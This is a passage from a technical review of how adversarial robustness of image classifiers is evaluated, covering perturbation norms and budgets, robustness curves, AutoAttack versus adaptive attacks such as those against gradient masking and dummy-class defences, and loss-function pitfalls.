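A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an attack changes every one of them by the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

which is about 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack can instead spend its whole budget on a single value and change it by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Of the four perturbations below, only the second fits the usual budget in all three norms:

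| Perturbation | ℓ∞ size (budget 0.031) | ℓ2 size (budget 0.5) | ℓ1 size (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 254 values change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| All 3,072 values change by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.7 |
| One value changes by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Real perturbations come close to these extremes. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 0.25 for ℓ2. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the ℓ2 length of the successful ℓ∞ perturbations was 43.6 to 55.4 times their largest single change. This ratio reaches its maximum of √3072, or 55.4, when every value changes by the same amount. These perturbations were therefore at least five times as long as the ℓ2 budget allowed.

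On a network trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations, the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 52% of images and the ℓ2 attack on 8%. Garaev and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ perturbations are much harder to resist. However, the two attacks' perturbations differed in length, which could explain much of the gap. Garaev and colleagues also question whether the usual budgets are well chosen.

There is no neutral way to convert a budget in one norm into a budget in another. An ℓ2 budget must be at least 1.66 to include every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.03. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) instead chose budgets that give the two sets of allowed perturbations equal volume, which matches an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

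They proved that two such regions share almost none of their volume in high dimensions. For CIFAR images, they report a shared fraction of at most 10⁻⁵⁷⁸. The formula in their proof gives a much weaker bound of about 10⁻¹³, which is still negligible. They argue that a defence against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore unlikely to work against ℓ2 attacks.

The argument is unconvincing because attacks don't choose points in these regions at random. In Araujo and colleagues' own tests on an ordinary network, most Carlini–Wagner perturbations lay inside both regions. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations also raised accuracy against ℓ2 PGD from 0% to 37%, compared with 52% for training with ℓ2 perturbations.

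The ℓ∞ training also changed the perturbations that the ℓ2 attack found. Their average ℓ2 length stayed at 0.83, but the largest change to any single value rose from an average of 0.075 to 0.200, a size that the ℓ∞ training had not covered.

### Robustness to several kinds of perturbation

If a model resists one kind of perturbation, an attacker may switch to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 4/255 and an ℓ1 perturbation of up to about 7.8. A network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but 16.4% when the attacker could choose. Training on whichever perturbation was worse for each image raised accuracy against this attacker to 61.1%. A single network that matched the networks trained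 on each norm alone could reach at most 66.2%.

An attacker can also combine kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network on both ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations and shifts of the image. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind and 56.0% when the attacker could use part of each budget. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that mixing these norms in this way gives the attacker no advantage against a linear model over using the better one alone. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) extends the training to combinations by picking at random among ℓ∞ perturbations, rotations and shifts, and mixtures of the two.

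Changing the norm can also make a good search algorithm fail, so that a network looks more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network seemed fairly robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks such as PGD, but gradient-free attacks succeeded. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an ℓ∞ attack can't raise them past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, but the gradient for those pixels is zero until it does, so PGD can't tell which ones to change.

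The budgets also affect whether robustness seems to carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks on networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks used six or seven budgets for each of five kinds of perturbation: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, limited changes to the frequency values that JPEG compression uses, and elastic deformations, which bend the image smoothly.

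Training against large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other attacks. Training under ℓ2 gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than training under ℓ∞, but higher accuracy against every other attack. Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that held across the whole range of budgets. To show why, they picked an unbalanced range, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

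Robustness sometimes carries over from one threat model to another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models, most of them defended, with 15 attacks. Adversarially trained models were the most robust, including under some threat models that their training hadn't covered. Dong and colleagues also tested defences under threat models for which their designers had claimed no robustness, but stress that this was not meant to contradict the original results.

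### How the threat model reorders attacks

Changing the threat model can also change which attack is strongest. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* by splitting known attacks into components and recombining them into 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Each attack used one of four losses, one of three ways of weighting the input values, one of three norms and one of four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without Carlini and Wagner's change of variables.

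They ran the attacks on seven datasets, including network traffic and malware as well as images. They then compared each attack's accuracy curve with that of a hypothetical Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy at each budget. The smaller the area between the two curves, the higher the attack ranked. No single attack was best at every budget. In some threat models, they also counted computing time, adding $\theta$ times the time taken to the perturbation's size, with $\theta$ between 0 and 2.

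On MNIST, the rankings were fairly stable when only the weight given to computing time changed, but they did not carry over between norms, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. For example, a random start can be useful under ℓ∞, where it uses no extra budget if it stays within the limit. It can be harmful under ℓ0 because it changes nearly every value, which immediately uses up most of the budget.

The ranking of attacks also depended on the defence, even when the norm stayed the same. The ten best ℓ2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chose attacks by their success on undefended models could therefore choose some of the worst for testing a defence.

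The ranking of attacks also depends on how they are scored. Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the budget each needed to bring MNIST accuracy below 1%. DeepFool came 136th of the 192 ℓ2 attacks because it never brought accuracy that low, although its curve of accuracy against budget fell almost vertically at tiny budgets and was clearly among the best. Under such a rule, a few images on which an attack fails can decide its rank.

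### From one budget to a curve

The same problem arises when ranking defences. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network scored 62% and a network trained with a loss designed to give provable robustness scored 57%. The order reversed at the larger budgets, where the adversarially trained network scored 32% against 43% at 4/255 and 8% against 27% at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets in this range, so a researcher could have made either network look better without choosing an unusual budget.

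Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported only one budget. They recommend plotting robust accuracy or error against the budget, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed. Such a curve can also show that training has adapted a network to one budget. On MNIST, one network's curve changed slope at about 0.1, the budget used in its training. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond that distance from many images.

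Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned this advice into a benchmark in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They use minimum-norm attacks to plot each model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, and call this plot its robustness–perturbation curve. Their attack frontier is the curve for AttackBench's hypothetical best attack, which keeps the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. This frontier can be lower than the Pareto Ensemble Attack's curve, which uses one attack for all the images at a given budget.

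Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles. Starting with no attacks, they added an attack or ran one for longer at each step, choosing whichever option brought the ensemble closest to the frontier per extra pass through the model, as measured by AttackBench's optimality score. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it.

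They tested this on 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They used 17 models to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to check them. On those 13, the largest ensemble compared with AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget ensemble, as follows:

| Norm | Models on which it did at least as well over the whole curve | Models on which it did at least as well at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, compared with AutoAttack |
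|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new ensemble was clearly stronger than AutoAttack under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, it cut robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞ at the usual budget, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger. The comparison over whole curves may slightly favour the new ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. This overstates robust accuracy under AutoAttack wherever the true curve lies below those lines.

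### How much the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues then ranked the defences with AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in accuracy. At the usual ℓ2 budget, five of the CIFAR-10 models had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of less than two points could move a model several places. Differences between models also tend to be small at very low budgets, where few attacks succeed, and at very high ones, where nearly all do. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order above the usual budget, so most of the changes in rank under that norm probably happened below it.

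Other changes are too large to dismiss in this way. To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compute a Defense Optimality Index. This is the area under a model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary best defence, which for each image is as robust as the most robust model in the pool. Four CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2 show how much it can differ from accuracy at one budget:

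| Norm used in training | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Whole-curve score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (model C19) | 70.3% | 59.5 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (model C9) | 58.9% | 60.4 |
| ℓ∞ (model C6) | 62.7% | 54.2 |
| ℓ1 (model C8) | 62.2% | 73.9 |

C19 leads C9 by more than 11 points at the usual budget, but their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 is slightly ahead overall. C6 and C8 are nearly equal at the usual budget but differ by almost 20 points over the whole curve.

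The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest harmful perturbations, so a few very robust images can raise it a lot. Suppose model A withstands perturbations up to size 2 on each of two images, while model B withstands up to 1 on the first and 5 on the second. At a budget of 1.5, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%, but the area under B's curve is 3, compared with 2 for A. Whether B is the better model depends on whether perturbations of size 5 matter.

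The index avoids choosing a budget but still depends on the norm. These are some of the models' ranks among the 20 for CIFAR-10:

| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (C16) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 (C8) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 (C11) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ (C6) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (C9) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each model trained on one norm came first under that norm. C6's robust accuracy was 66.7% at the usual ℓ∞ budget but 7.8% at the usual ℓ1 budget, so calling it the most robust of the 20 models would be misleading without naming the norm. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where three models from one research group ranked in the top four under every norm.

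Scores also depend on which attacks and models are in the pool. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the benchmark doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

### When the change alters what people see

Counting every changed prediction as a mistake makes sense only if the original label still fits the altered image. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so much that people would call it a dog, a model that answers "dog" has arguably made no error.

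Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how often this happens at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and misclassified the other 2,629 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these perturbed images. The three people averaged about 25 points lower accuracy on them than on the originals.

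Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

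They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full benchmark, and their projections for ever larger networks level off at roughly the same score. If the estimate is right, part of the gap between today's models and 100% is due to bad test images.

These figures are rough because three people from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The 90% estimate also assumes that people would correctly label every image on which the attack failed. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing those images could only raise its score. Still, the 25-point drop is large, and every person's accuracy fell by at least 21 points.

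How a perturbation of 8/255 looks to people also depends on the images and the attacked model. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network was adversarially trained. They cite earlier work which found that perturbations made for such networks fool people more easily. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured perturbations of 8/255 with LPIPS, which compares images by their activations in a neural network. The average difference was 0.067, close to the 0.074 caused by cropping two pixels and resizing the image. A minority of the perturbations were visible on close inspection.

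How visible a perturbation is can also depend on the attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looked for perturbed images in a mixed set. They flagged 42% of those made by one attack at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In a second test, with four attacks at 16/255, they flagged 84% of one attack's images but about 30% of another's. An equal ℓ∞ budget therefore doesn't make two attacks equally noticeable. However, people can notice a perturbation and still see the same object, and these tests didn't measure whether their labels changed.

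*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images perturbed within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most people called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the model had. Two chosen images can't show how common this is, but they support the note's argument that benchmarks shouldn't automatically count a model's error as a failure when people make the same one.

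A small budget also excludes the opposite error, in which an image changes a lot but the model keeps its original answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies these cases and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps with them.

Doubts about whether the original label still fits a perturbed image affect whole-curve scores more than results at the usual budget. If some perturbations of 8/255 change what people see, larger ones probably do so more often. A model can therefore gain credit for keeping a label that no longer fits the image. Stopping the curve at the size where people's answers begin to change would limit this problem, but researchers would need to measure that size for each norm and dataset.

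### The case for a fixed budget

When papers all report accuracy at one fixed budget, such as 8/255, readers can compare defences that different groups tested years apart. A fixed budget also makes it easy to check a claim that a model is robust on an image, because a single harmful perturbation within the budget disproves it. A score based on the area under the whole curve is harder to interpret. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is strong at small perturbations or large ones, and they advise evaluators to consider which sizes matter for their purpose.

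The other argument concerns computation. At the usual budgets, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 7,006 passes on the 13 test models, depending on the model and norm, while the largest of the new ensembles has a limit of 12,000. Tracing a whole curve takes little extra computation with a minimum-norm attack but much more with a fixed-budget attack, although Carlini and colleagues note that a binary search for each image reduces the computation needed.

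Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. An evaluator can test the new defence with the 4,000-pass ensemble and reject it if its curve is already below the established model's 12,000-pass curve, since more passes can only lower the new curve. In their example, this was enough to reject C9 in favour of C6 under ℓ∞. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack could lower it enough to reverse the decision.

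## Whether a standard set of attacks is enough

Some researchers think that every new defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence, because defences can fail in ways that existing attacks don't exploit. Others prefer to run the same attacks on every model, because the strength of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is the best-known standard set. Later attacks have barely improved on it for some defences but have halved the measured robustness of others.

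### The case for tailored attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues found three causes. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient. Some were random, so a single gradient reflected only one random draw. Others passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

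They devised a way round each. Suppose a defence cleans an image with a function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$, and $g$ rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is zero almost everywhere. But $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can run the full defence to get the model's output and then compute the gradient as if $g$ had left the image alone:

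$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)} .$$

This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but on average it points in a useful direction. Leaving $g$ out made the attack much weaker or useless. For random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. For the long chains, they rewrote the problem so that the attack no longer had to differentiate through the chain.

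These attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The figures are for the defences alone, although some designers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, kept 47% accuracy.

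Researchers then began to attack their own defences more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 recent defences, chosen to represent different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the published figures. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

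Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Others had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to causing an error, so even maximising it perfectly might fail. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own, and all used known tools. But no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

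In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that researchers have shown to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them.

### The case for a fixed set

The same 13 cases are also a reason not to rely on adaptive attacks. Nearly all the designers had tried one on their own defence, and outsiders still found weaknesses they had missed. Someone who has spent months on a defence may not be the best person to break it, and a reader of the paper can't easily tell a strong adaptive attack from a weak one.

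Croce and Hein similarly argued that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation, because there was no reliable procedure that worked without tuning for each defence. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Both sides could therefore accept a paper that reports AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, and they disagree mainly about papers that report AutoAttack alone.

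Automation may also weaken the objection that adaptive attacks depend on skill. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language-model agents can write an attack from a defence's paper and code. It contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the published version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences but 37% of the real ones. Much stronger models have come out since, so agents can probably break more of these defences now. Even the 2025 figures suggest that the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was too strong.

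### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user chooses only the norm and the budget. Two of them are versions of APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts the step size by a rule instead of keeping it fixed.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed region. It has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves the step size if either of these is true:

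- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- The step size didn't change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best point it has found. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and reaches 1/255 after four halvings. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

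The attack explores during the long first stretch and refines what it has found during the shorter later ones. If the user allows more steps, the exploration lasts longer, so the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. PGD with the same momentum tended to level off at a lower loss, whichever fixed step size Croce and Hein used.

The gain in robust accuracy was more modest. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where the best version of PGD used a step size fixed at twice the perturbation budget.

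One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large. The other uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The Carlini–Wagner logit gap is less fragile than cross-entropy, but it also grows with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble there too. For a target class $t$, the targeted DLR loss is

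$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 8, 5 and 3, the first class is correct and the second is the target, the loss is −2/6, or about −0.33.

AutoAttack runs this version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

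The third attack is FAB, a minimum-norm attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target class at a time, again for nine target classes. The untargeted form needs the gradient of every class's score at each step, which takes too much computation and memory when there are hundreds of classes.

The last is the Square attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the other three fail. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

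### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. In that case its figure was 0.03 points higher than the designers' own, which came from a version of PGD that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation. Of the 49 models without a random component, 13 lost more than 10 points, including 8 that lost more than 30. Most of the other drops were under five points.

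A few of the CIFAR-10 and MNIST models show why AutoAttack combines different attacks. They include two defences by Atzmon and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues, and one called k-winners-take-all. The last keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps around and its gradient is of little use. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

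| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
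| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks came within half a percentage point of each other, as expected if strong attacks do equal damage. On the other CIFAR-10 models, at least one attack failed badly. Testing Pang and colleagues' network only with a cross-entropy attack would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48%, when the true figure was zero.

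APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. Across all 49 models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack. At their worst, FAB was 59 points behind, Square was 70 behind and APGD with cross-entropy was 89 behind.

Tramèr and colleagues broke k-winners-take-all with an attack tailored to it. AutoAttack was not tailored to this defense, but it still cut the accuracy from the 52.4% reported by the designers to 18.5%. This is good evidence for the fixed set of attacks, because it found many more errors than the designers' own evaluation.

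However, Croce and Hein had to change AutoAttack for defences with a random component. They averaged 20 gradients at every step of APGD and 20 model outputs at every step of Square. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the model can undo the misclassification. With these changes, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure in all nine tests of random defences, and more than 10 points lower in seven. The standard set could cover these defences only because its designers knew about the problem and prepared for it.

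### Dummy classes

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that AutoAttack was not designed for. The defence, from 2024, gives a model with $K$ classes another $K$ outputs, one "dummy" class paired with each real class. Its designers trained the model to assign ordinary images to their real class and perturbed images to the paired dummy. The model's prediction treats both as the same answer, so an image assigned to "dummy cat" gets the label "cat".

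A made-up example with three of the logits shows what happens under attack:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | Cat |
| After an attack on "cat" alone | 2 | 5 | 3 | Cat |
| After an attack on both | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | Dog |

A standard attack tries to make some other output higher than the correct one:

$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i < 0 .$$

In the second row, this is 2 − 5 = −3, so the attack has met its goal, yet the model still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to make a different real class, or its dummy, higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat":

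$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0 .$$

In the second row, this is 5 − 3 = 2, so the attack has failed. In the third row it is −0.5.

Most standard attacks push the image into the dummy class because that is the easiest way to meet their objective. Attacks that use cross-entropy push hardest towards the most likely wrong output, which training has made the paired dummy class for a perturbed image. The Square attack uses no gradients but has the same weakness, because it also compares the correct output with the highest of the others.

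DAWA attacks both outputs at once. Its loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

$$L = \alpha \, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}} .$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the logits divided by the gap between the two highest, and $c$ controls how sharply the weight shifts. If the two outputs are equal, each gets half the weight. In the second row of the example, "dummy cat" leads "cat" by 3, so with $c = 2$ it gets more than 99% of the weight.

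Yu and colleagues tested three forms of adversarial training combined with dummy classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Training combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
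| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

These figures are from the paper's text and main table. A chart in the paper gives slightly different ones for the first network: 56.80% for AutoAttack, 35.60% for the short version of DAWA and 26.42% for the long one. With either set, measured robustness is about half as high under the long version as under AutoAttack.

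The change reverses a comparison with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which scored 44.04%. The first network scores more than 14 points higher than that under AutoAttack, but more than 14 points lower under DAWA. Because the architectures differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dummy classes, but the DAWA result removes the apparent reason to prefer them.

DAWA is an adaptive attack in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. It is a simple gradient attack whose loss matches the defence's decision rule, and finding that loss required understanding the defence rather than more computation. DAWA typically beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps.

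An evaluator might also be able to repair AutoAttack by adding each dummy class's probability to that of its real class before the attack begins. The model would then look like an ordinary classifier with $K$ classes, and standard attacks would search for real errors. Yu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this test. If the repair worked, the failure would be in how evaluators connected AutoAttack to the model, not in AutoAttack's four search algorithms, but someone would still have to study the defence to know that the repair was needed.

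### Rounding errors and misleading losses

Other recent work challenges AutoAttack's components on ordinary classifiers. DAWA's division by the gap between the top two logits is from earlier work on numerical error, which some of the same researchers analysed in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). While an attack has yet to succeed, the part of the cross-entropy gradient that it most needs is

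$$(1 - p_{\pi_1})\, \nabla_x (z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1}),$$

where $p_{\pi_1}$ is the probability of the predicted class. This part shows how to close the gap between the top two logits, but the more confident the model is, the smaller it gets.

Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which allows rounding errors of around $10^{-7}$. If the top logit leads by 16, then $1 - p_{\pi_1}$ is also about $10^{-7}$, and rounding errors can outweigh the useful part of the gradient. If it leads by more than about 103, the runner-up's probability becomes exactly zero. An ℓ∞ attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can work with tiny gradients, but not with wrong or missing signs.

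Dividing the logits by the gap makes the new gap 1, however confident the model is. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 become 5, 4 and 2.5, and so do logits of 1,000, 800 and 500. In both cases the top class gets a probability of about 69%, which leaves a large enough gradient for the attack to follow. The analysis also found that the best scaling factor is close to 1, the value earlier work had chosen by experiment.

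On Atzmon and colleagues' network, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with ordinary cross-entropy, 40.12% under an attack with the rescaled loss, and 39.77% under AutoAttack. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, it was 65.95% with the rescaled loss and 65.87% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack kept a larger lead on some models, including one where accuracy was 39.76% under AutoAttack and 47.05% with the rescaled loss. Rounding therefore explains some of the worst failures of cross-entropy, and correcting it makes a single attack nearly as good as AutoAttack's full set on many models. These results don't show that AutoAttack's own measurements were far off.

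Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, found a fault in cross-entropy that has nothing to do with rounding. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an error requires some wrong class to overtake it. They give an example of two perturbations of one image, within the same budget:

| | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
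| First perturbation | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | No error |
| Second perturbation | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Error |

The first perturbation has the higher loss but causes no error, because it spreads the probability taken from the correct class over many wrong classes. An attack that only maximises cross-entropy would select it. Liu and colleagues call such cases high-loss non-adversarial examples and estimate that they affect 1.5% to 3% of images. These examples also weaken the view that strong attacks are interchangeable because they reach similar losses, since the perturbation with the higher loss can be the one that fails to cause an error.

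Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) is an attack that works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then aims to widen the highest wrong class's lead over the correct class while holding down the second-highest probability, then the third-highest, and so on. This concentrates probability in one wrong class. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images that a Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on, and SDM failed on only 20 of those.

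SDM clearly beat APGD, but it was only about level with AutoAttack. These are attack success rates on CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways:

| Training method | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% | 59.02% |
| MART | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% | 55.35% |
| HAT | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% | 53.78% |
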